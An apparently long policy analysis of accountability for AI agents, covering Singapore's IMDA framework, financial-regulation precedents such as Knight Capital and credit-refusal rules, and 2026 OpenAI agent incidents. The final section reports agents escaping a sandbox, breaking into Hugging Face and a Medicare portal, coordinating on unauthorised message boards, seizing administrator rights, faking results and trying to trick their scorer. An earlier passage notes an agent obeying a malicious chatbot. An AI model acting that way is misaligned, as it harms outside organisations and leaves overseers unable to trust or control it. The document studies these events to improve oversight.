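If a report cites a repealed tax rule, the AI Factory may have connected the agents to an outdated source, the risk team may have failed to object, and the specialist should have noticed. PwC can investigate all three while the use case owner still answers for the whole system. This is the arrangement's main strength, because otherwise each team could blame the others. One gap is that the published description does not give any of the four roles the job of keeping the templates up to date.

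It also places a lot of responsibility on the specialist who approves the draft. This is fair if PwC gives that person an hour to check it, but if the time saved by the agents means the specialist has to check ten drafts in that hour, they could become the "liability sponge" that Fink warns about. PwC's system is also an easy case, since it writes internal reports and its mistakes don't directly cause an outsider to lose a job.

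### Dealing with suppliers

Outside the firm, IMDA identifies four kinds of supplier but doesn't list separate duties for each. Instead, it advises the deployer to settle the suppliers' obligations by contract. The employer in the recruitment example might need to agree the following:

| Supplier | Its part in the example | What the employer should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model inside the recruiting agent | Which version the agent uses, and how much notice the employer gets of a change |
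| Platform provider | Runs the service on which the agent operates | Who can read the data and logs, and how long the provider keeps them |
| Tool provider | Supplies the CV reader, the email connection or the rating service | What each tool records, and how it limits access |
| System provider | Builds and sells the recruiting agent | What the agent can do, how well it must perform, and who handles security |

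If the employer has no contract with the model developer, the system provider has to pass on the information. One company may fill several of these roles.

If a supplier won't offer adequate controls or logs, IMDA suggests looking for another product, building one in-house or using the agent for something less sensitive. When an agent comes inside another company's software, the drug company MSD confines it to that supplier's own product by default, because the supplier may not have tested how it behaves elsewhere. MSD has 75,000 employees and can probably insist on such limits, but a small employer may have to accept the supplier's terms or do without the agent.

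### Identity and borrowed authority

IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. A central system should issue and track these identities, so the company knows which agents it has and can remove those it no longer needs. The records should also show the capacity in which an agent acted, such as independently or on behalf of a particular person.

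Each agent's identity should be traceable to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Tracing it to a supervising agent only works if that agent is traceable to a person or department, because software can't be held accountable. Tracing it to a department is not ideal either, because if 40 people work there, an investigator still has to find out who was in charge of the agent.

IMDA also adopts the rule of thumb that nobody should delegate more authority than they have. An agent should normally get only the access it needs for the task, for a limited time, and should not be able to transfer that access. In the delegation chain that starts with Dale, the recruiting agent could therefore request a new, narrower permission for the scoring agent but should not hand over its own.

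The rule is harder to apply when several people share an agent. Suppose an office agent works for both Dale, who is allowed to see salaries, and Marsh, who is not. If the agent holds both sets of permissions at once, Marsh could learn a colleague's salary by asking it.

City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had an outside firm, Knovel Engineering, test for this kind of leak. The testers logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden subjects. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. They also gave the agent partly correct technical details to see whether it would fill in the rest. The framework describes the method but not how often the agent leaked anything.

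Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, has a stricter design for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out which employees' records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent has no access to salaries or bank details. The cap would stop a payment ten times too large, but not a small overpayment within the margin the director allowed.

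Such internal controls do little to help a company that receives a message from somebody else's agent. In November 2026 the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where different parties could verify an agent's identity and mandate. The government supported the aim but did not commit to a registry, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). GovTech, the government's technology agency, is developing an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the domain name system, which matches web addresses to computers, could also identify agents.

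### When a person has to approve

IMDA leaves each organisation to decide which actions need a person's approval, but suggests four grounds for requiring it. The action may have high stakes, like making a final decision in health care. It may be irreversible, like making a payment or sending an email. It may be unusual, like choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Or the user may have set a limit, such as a price above which purchases need approval.

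The recruiting agent's rejections qualify because they are emails and because they could make the employer liable for discrimination. MDDI (2026) was stricter in a written answer to Parliament in May, saying that no high-stakes or irreversible action should go ahead without human review. An employer with 50,000 applicants would find such review difficult. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also makes the degree of oversight depend on the risk, but it makes oversight a legal duty.

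IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, because reviewers are unlikely to read a long log. A yes or no may be enough for access to a database, but a reviewer should be able to edit a complicated plan. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written justification. If the reviewer can't be reached, the software should block the action.

CodeBuddy, the programming agent of the Chinese technology company Tencent, has different approval rules for different actions. It can read files without approval. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. Permanent permission saves programmers from approving the same command repeatedly, but it also means that nobody reviews later uses. CodeBuddy therefore asks for approval again if a later command looks suspicious, and it explains complex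 commands in plain language.

Organisations can also reduce the number of approval requests by making mistakes harmless. GovTech found that constant approvals burdened staff who used its programming agents. It now lets them run the agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, where some commands no longer need approval. This works for code but not for a rejection email, which affects the applicant as soon as it arrives.

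### Sorting IT requests at Dayos

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, uses an agent to handle its own employees' IT requests. Before launching the agent, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work at each step. Dayos used these scores to sort the types of request into three tiers.

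| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
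| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

In the automated tier, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who raised the ticket accepts or rejects it. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a cross-section of these tickets, with the agent's recorded reasoning and a confidence score for each. (IMDA's word is "biweekly", which could also mean twice a week.)

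The system saves engineers' time for the tickets where their judgement matters most. But Dayos is too confident that it can correct any error in the automated tier without lasting damage. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but by then the impostor may have copied confidential files. Requiring the employee's confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the impostor would be the one confirming.

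The tiers also overlap. Access requests are automated and permission changes are reserved for people, but granting access usually means changing someone's permissions. The agent reads each ticket and decides how to handle it, so it could mistakenly assign a dangerous request to the automated tier.

A fortnightly audit can easily miss such mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent closes 300 tickets in two weeks and gets six of them wrong. A reviewer who checks 30 at random has only a 47% chance of picking at least one of the six. Checking 100 would raise the chance to 91%. The reviewer must then recognise the mistake, and the agent's reasoning may not help, since IMDA warns that it may not be a faithful explanation. Comparing what the employee asked for with what actually changed in the system would be better.

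### Are the reviewers paying attention?

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the reviewer would notice a problem. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight and suggests measuring the override rate (the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change) and the response time (how long reviewers take to decide). A low override rate or a very short response time may mean that reviewers are approving everything automatically.

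But a low override rate may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If reviewers never overrule a correct proposal, the relationship is simple:

override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

An employer can't work out the other two numbers from the override rate alone, but it can estimate them by planting errors, a method the framework doesn't mention. The employer adds fictional applications to the queue, each with a known mistake in the agent's proposal, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports test security staff similarly, by showing them X-ray images of weapons that aren't in the bags.

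In the following invented example, two teams of recruiters each review 1,000 real rejections and 50 planted errors.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Real rejections overruled | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Estimated share of errors caught | 90% | 10% |
| Estimated errors among the real rejections | About 11 | About 100 |
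| Estimated errors that reached applicants | About 1 | About 90 |

The two teams have the same override rate, but Team A is carefully supervising a good agent, while Team B is letting through about 90 wrongful rejections. With only 50 planted errors, these estimates are rough. Team B's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, which would mean its agent made between about 45 and 300 errors, at least four times as many as Team A's.

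The planted errors have to resemble mistakes the agent really makes, because recruiters who spot a CV with a missing page may still overlook a current job recorded as finished. The employer should tell recruiters that it runs such tests, but not which cases are fictional, and make sure a planted error can't affect a real applicant. If it doesn't want to trick its staff, it can instead ask an experienced recruiter to recheck 100 approved rejections from each team. Based on the figures above, this would find about nine mistakes from Team B and probably none from Team A.

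Response times help explain a poor result. If Team B spends five seconds on each application, it can't be reading the CVs. If it spends ten minutes and still misses most of the errors, the recruiters may not know enough to recognise them. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but don't know enough about programming to review it. Long response times can be misleading, however, because a recruiter may leave an application open while doing something else.

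IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's. An employer should not assume these reviewers are at fault. In Team B, a recruiter who overruled 8% of rejections would stand out, but might be the only one doing the job properly. The employer also should not set a target for overrides, because recruiters could meet it by overruling the agent when it was right.

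### What legal force could the framework acquire?

The framework carries no penalty for companies that ignore it, but some of them may break other laws. MDDI (2025) told Parliament that broad legislation, including the Personal Data Protection Act and the Workplace Fairness Act, covers many of the risks. The Workplace Fairness Act, which the ministry still described as "upcoming" in July 2026, will require employers to use fair and merit-based practices, including when they use AI.

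IMDA's recommendations could also become binding indirectly. A customer could write them into a contract, for example by requiring its supplier to give every agent a separate identity, and sue if the supplier did not. In a negligence case, a court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done. When the MP Cai Yinzhou asked in August what standard of care applied to organisations whose agents act without human review, MDDI (2026) referred to the framework's general principles and gave no legal standard.

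Regulators of particular industries can go further. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued guidelines on managing AI risks in October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and take effect a year after they were issued. The guidelines set out what the central bank expects of the institutions it supervises. They are separate from IMDA's framework but also call for clear accountability, including for AI from outside suppliers.

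Parliament could also turn some of the recommendations into law. In July the MP Alex Yeo asked whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about jobs. MDDI (2026) did not commit to this, replying that the need for regulation depends on how organisations use a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It added that guidelines may start as optional and give regulators useful feedback for later policies.

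The government's position may be shifting. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health database, a minister told Parliament in October that the existing rules applied to agents but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

### Companies marking their own work

The case studies are one of the framework's best features because they show how companies have tried to apply general advice, but they are weak evidence that the advice works. IMDA invites organisations to submit their experiences as examples of responsible deployment, which gives a company little reason to report its failures. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but doesn't say how many tickets its agent got wrong. PwC doesn't say what share of drafts its specialists had to correct.

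Workday contributed a case study of an agent that helps screen candidates for jobs at Workday itself. The company says the agent explains its recommendations and can't make hiring decisions. The case study doesn't mention Mobley's lawsuit over the software Workday supplies to other employers. A court may test a very similar claim in that lawsuit.

Another case study seems to conflict with IMDA's own advice to give agents only the minimum data they need. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and has designed the system to have access to as much information as possible. The company is more careful with an agent that talks to outsiders, whose questions employees check first, but the framework doesn't discuss the contrast.

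Google and several Singapore government agencies were more candid about failures in their joint tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. One agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, put unnecessary personal details into the application in a significant number of cases. In another test, the agent sometimes followed a malicious chatbot's instructions to visit arbitrary websites. A company that plans to use such an agent learns more from these failures than from a list of safeguards.

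Outside testing could improve the evidence. In October IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The scheme would help most if IMDA also asked for the test results, including error rates, before publishing a case study.

A more basic objection is that the framework carries no sanction. A careless employer can ignore every recommendation, and applicants have no way to find out. Even an employer that adopts them all has no forum to answer to, in Bovens's terms. When the MP Sylvia Lim asked in May what would lead the government to make the framework enforceable in high-risk sectors, MDDI did not name any condition.

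The best argument for guidance over a detailed law is that IMDA can revise guidance within months. It expanded the framework four months after the launch and added a kit for testing agents in October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) links the kit to reports of agents acting in unintended ways. By contrast, the EU's high-risk rules for recruitment became law in 2024 but won't apply until December 2027. Teo has said that the errors and risks of agents are "honestly not completely well understood", in remarks quoted by Fintech News Singapore. A detailed law written now could therefore easily require the wrong safeguards.

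This is a good argument for keeping the newer advice voluntary, such as the advice on measuring automation bias or testing several agents together. It is less convincing for the recommendation that every agent's identity be traceable to someone responsible for it. IMDA does not list that recommendation among the main changes in version 1.5, and a law could require it without specifying a technology.

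## Finance: trading algorithms, credit refusals and named managers

Singapore asks companies to limit what their AI agents can do, record what the agents do and name someone who is accountable for them. Financial regulators imposed similar duties on firms using automated systems long before AI agents existed, and most of those duties are binding. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and brokers with direct access to US stock exchanges have had to put automatic limits on their orders since 2011.

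### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, SMARS, automatically split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, traced the loss back nine years. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes this sequence:

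1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had completed a customer's order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
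4. On 1 August, orders with the switch on reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. With no working counter, it went on trading after it had completed the customers' orders.

SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading, and removed the new code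 from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

An organisation that runs AI agents could easily repeat these failures. Even a perfect error log prevents harm only if someone reads it in time or the error automatically stops the system. Reverting to an earlier version before anyone knows the cause can also make things worse.

### Limits, and a signature

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, look like duplicates, or would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset financial limit. Each broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

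The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The trading loss was nearly forty times as large, so a broker has good reason to control its software whatever the regulator does. An employer whose agent wrongly rejects job applicants, however, may never notice any loss.

The chief executive's certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The chief executive had not noticed this drafting error, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar one. But correct wording would not have protected Knight, because the reviews behind the certificate had never covered the possibility that SMARS might malfunction. Having to sign gives an executive a reason to ask awkward questions, but it can't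 replace a competent review.

Limits of this kind suit AI agents because they work even if nobody understands why the software acted. A bank can cap an agent's payments inside the payment system, where the agent can't change the cap. The market access rule also requires limits on totals, which matters for agents that can choose how to reach a goal. For example, an agent limited to £10,000 per payment might split a £50,000 invoice into six equal payments. Each would be within that limit, but a daily limit of £20,000 would stop the third. A chief executive could honestly certify that these limits exist and work, but nobody could certify what the agent will do within them.

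A limit only catches harm that software can measure, and software cannot distinguish a wrongly refused loan from a correct refusal.

### The algorithm behind a trade

Investment firms in the EU must report their trades to a regulator, normally by the end of the next working day. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which has applied since January 2018, separate fields of the report identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm and the one responsible for carrying it out. The firm identifies a person by a code based on an official identifier, such as a passport number, and an algorithm by a code that is unique to that set of program code or trading strategy and is never reused. If several people or algorithms were involved, the firm picks the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance.

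Those were the rules in June 2025, when the European Securities and Markets Authority asked for views on how to simplify transaction reporting. A reform could change or remove the fields.

The codes let a regulator investigating suspicious trades look for other trades by the same algorithm. They would be less informative for an AI agent. For example, a fund's agent might read the news, get a valuation of a company from a second agent and then decide to buy the company's shares. The decision field has room for only one code, so the report wouldn't show that the valuation came from the second agent. It would also be unclear whether the agent needs a new code when its memory grows or its supplier updates the language model.

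The report also lists either a person or an algorithm as the decision-maker, but not both, unlike an audit trail that records "Dale, through recruit-07". If the report gives only the algorithm's code, the regulator has to ask the firm who was in charge of the algorithm.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to send a notice. In the notice, the lender must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

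A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. It can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or didn't score enough points. Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions take a similar approach. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

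For a traditional scoring system, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. The reasons for refusal are the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below them. In this invented example, the pass mark is 100.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts compared with income | 22 | 40 | 18 |
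| Time in current job | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 17 | None |
| Total | 75 | 105 | 30 |

The lender would give the applicant's debts and time in the job as the principal reasons. These are easy to work out because each factor has its own points. In a complex machine-learning model, the effect of one factor may depend on all the others, and some lenders might be tempted to say they can't explain the result.

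The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, rejected that excuse in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It took the position that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the standard form when it wasn't the real one. For example, a lender that refused someone because of their profession could not write "insufficient projected income".

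The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In a statement quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

Withdrawing the circulars had limited legal effect because they only interpreted the law. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and neither exempts lenders that use complicated software. Applicants can also sue a lender under the Act, whereas Colorado leaves enforcement of its new duties to the attorney general. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn circulars in court. But lenders now have less reason to fear that the federal regulator will test their explanations.

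Suppose a bank's agent reads applicants' bank statements, works out their debts, passes the figures to a scoring model and sends the refusals. It mistakes one applicant's monthly transfers to her own savings account for loan repayments. The scoring model then receives a debt figure that is too high, and the refusal notice correctly gives her debts as a reason. She will realise something is wrong if she has no debts, but if she has a car loan, she may well believe the notice, because Regulation B doesn't require the lender to tell her the figure it used or how her debts affected the result.

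The notice therefore works best when the figures come from the applicant's own form or from a credit report that she can check. If an agent works out the figures itself, the notice doesn't show that step. The bank could fix this by including those figures in the notice.

If a language model makes the credit decision without a score, the lender has no points to compare and would need the same counterfactual tests as an employer explaining a rejection under the GDPR. If these tests didn't produce a stable reason, the lender would have no reason it could lawfully give in the notice, and it should not let the model refuse applicants.

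### A manager for each area of business

The UK's Senior Managers Regime covers much more of a financial firm's work than the one set of controls that Knight's chief executive had to sign off on. Firms allocate responsibility for key areas of the business to named senior managers, whom the regulator must approve. Each manager has a formal Statement of Responsibilities, so after a failure in lending, for example, the regulator can look up who was responsible.

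To hold the manager accountable, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that area, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. A manager who supervised an agent sensibly would therefore have a defence if the agent still did something wrong.

In 2018, many customers of the British bank TSB lost access to their accounts when it moved them to a new computer system. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier responsible for the new system. Among other failings, he had not adequately questioned the supplier's assurance that it was ready. A manager who accepts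 a supplier's word that its AI lending agent is accurate could be making the same mistake.

Holding a named manager accountable suits AI agents better than requiring a one-line reason for each credit refusal or a single algorithm code for each trade, because the regulator doesn't have to find the step at which the agent made the decision. If a lending agent misread bank statements, the head of lending must be able to show that someone tested it on real statements, checked a sample of refusals and acted on complaints. The manager therefore has a personal reason to insist on good logs.

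Addleshaw Goddard notes that no senior manager has a prescribed responsibility for AI, so firms decide for themselves who is accountable for it. This could cause trouble if the technology department bought the agent, the lending department uses it and the risk department approved it. Creating a separate head of AI might make matters worse by giving the head of lending someone else to blame. It seems better to hold the head of lending responsible for lending, whether employees or agents do the work, and to record the other two departments' duties to that person.

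The UK government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability "robust", according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. These aims are compatible if the savings come from paperwork, such as faster approval of new managers.

### Where the regime comes under strain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, commissioned its executive director Sheldon Mills to study the long-term effects of AI. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, describes five roles a person can have when working with AI. The table applies them to a loan application.

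| Person's role | Example | Mills's view of the Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An employee asks the software to add up the applicant's income | Works |
| Collaborator | The employee and the software go through the application together | Works |
| Consultant | The software recommends a refusal and the employee decides | Works, but the employee may need to challenge the recommendation effectively |
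| Approver | The software prepares the refusal and the employee authorises it | Accountability stays clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | The software refuses applicants within set limits and the employee monitors the results | Under pressure, because meaningful human control is hard to prove |

No firm that contributed to the review wanted to change the regime's basic model of accountability, and Mills agrees that it still applies. The concern is that, without guidance, the regulator may struggle to identify who was responsible for an autonomous system's actions. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify what counts as reasonable steps when decisions are spread across several systems.

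The five roles are useful, but a firm can easily misidentify its own. An employee who accepts every recommendation without reading it isn't really making the decisions, so a senior manager who relies on human review should test it, for example by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

A parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). So far the FCA has offered examples. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects good and poor practices in areas including governance and accountability. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Examples have an advantage over detailed rules while the technology is changing quickly, but a manager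 whose career depends on having taken "reasonable steps" can fairly ask for something more definite.

In November the FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). A regulated firm and its senior managers remain accountable whether the firm built or bought the agent, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Firms must also establish how customers authorise transactions and whether customers understand how much authority they have given an agent. Technology companies must check whether they need FCA authorisation. An app that only displays financial information may not need it, but could if its agent can arrange a loan or make a payment.

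This last point addresses a weakness of the Senior Managers Regime, which applies only to regulated firms. The developer of a general-purpose model inside a bank's agent would normally have no senior manager answerable to the FCA. The bank's managers must answer for a model they cannot change or fully inspect.

Mills also wants the FCA to lead work on a framework for agents that act for consumers. A customer's instructions would form a verifiable mandate with a defined scope, limits and a way to revoke it, and firms would need evidence of what the agent did. Suppose a customer lets an agent move up to £500 a month between her savings accounts until June. Her bank could check each transfer against the mandate, and in a dispute both sides could see whether the agent had exceeded it.

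Mills would prefer the FCA to build these standards into its existing work on Open Finance, which lets customers share their financial data with other companies. Mills admits that agents may spread before this work is finished. The FCA hasn't committed to the framework, but plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with financial firms, technology companies and policymakers.

### American bank guidance leaves agents out

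US banks have had official guidance on the risks of their statistical models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve published the letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Much of the guidance would make sense for AI agents. It says banks should identify who is responsible for developing, checking and monitoring each model, keep an inventory of their models, and normally test each one before its first use. Independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed should examine it critically, which the guidance calls "effective challenge". Banks should also examine models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

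But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. The Federal Reserve tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that agents are therefore still subject to the general risk management expectations for banks. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to sort out many of the concerns about agents for themselves.

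The exclusion has less legal effect than it appears to, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They may act on the same grounds against a bank that fails to control an agent.

Because of the exclusion, the guidance can cover only part of a single decision. In the case of the misread savings transfers, it covers the scoring model, which is a traditional statistical model, but not the agent that worked out the debts and chose what to send to the model. The bank could test the scoring model thoroughly, find that it predicts defaults very well, and still refuse a good customer because the agent supplied the wrong figure.

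Banks are already deploying agents without any tests from their regulators. There is a reasonable case for leaving agents out of the guidance for now, because the guidance relies heavily on comparing a model's estimates with what later happened. That suits a model that predicts defaults, but an agent that reads documents, chooses tools and writes letters doesn't produce one estimate to compare. Mills makes a related point that a single test before launch doesn't always address the risks of general-purpose models well. But these problems are an argument for different tests.

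In July, the regulators were still planning to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Without waiting for the outcome, a bank can list its agents in the same inventory as its models, with a named person responsible for each. It can also test the whole chain by giving the agent a few hundred old bank statements and comparing the debts it reports with figures an employee has worked out by hand.

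## The OpenAI agent break-ins of 2026: what was recorded, who was told and who was pursued

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An OpenAI agent had also entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of this in September.

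The rejected job applicant had to deal with an employer and two suppliers, each holding part of the record. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and held most of the records, but outsiders still struggled to find out what had happened.

### The two break-ins

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, but they escaped.

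*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. The July dates below come mainly from their report and KQED.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start using unauthorised message boards, by OpenAI's later account |
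| June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up a message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the METR team publish their reports |
| September | Australia's government learns of the June breach, and the press reports it on the 23rd |

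Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was unaware of the attack as it happened, although its agents were leaving thousands of messages on OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble. Knight Capital's staff had likewise overlooked automatic warnings before its trading loss.

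The known damage was small for an attack by hundreds of agents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

Much less is public about the Medicare breach. Australia's prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The METR team did not investigate the breach.

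### What the agents' records showed

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

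The records also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first said the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Many agents had an impossible task, because an estimated 30–40% of the test's targets can't be hacked in the required way. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce a passing answer without doing the task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and looked for ways round this check. OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

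This account of the agents' motive relies partly on their own reasoning, which can differ from their actual reasons for acting. It is still more convincing than an explanation an agent gives afterwards, because the agents discussed their plans with each other as they carried them out, and their actions fit what they wrote.

The records are less helpful in showing who authorised the attack. The original instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target, but many agents later took assignments from other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, the investigators traced the assignments of nine back to a single coordinating agent, directly or through others. An "authorised by" column in an audit trail would therefore often list another agent. Following the entries back would eventually lead to the OpenAI staff who started the test, but they hadn't asked for an attack on Hugging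 Face.

### Gaps and false entries

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had deliberately faked. The investigators found only small, obvious fake experiments, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had, according to OpenAI, obtained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they can't exclude it. They could have checked this if OpenAI had regularly sent fingerprints of the log to an outsider, as in a hash chain.

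The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, though the team believes it had just over 90% of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

Perhaps the most awkward problem was the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and one described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

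The volume of logs can seriously limit their usefulness. An employer can compare one CV with eight log entries, but nobody can read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days. A regulator with the same files would need much more time or the help of an independent model.

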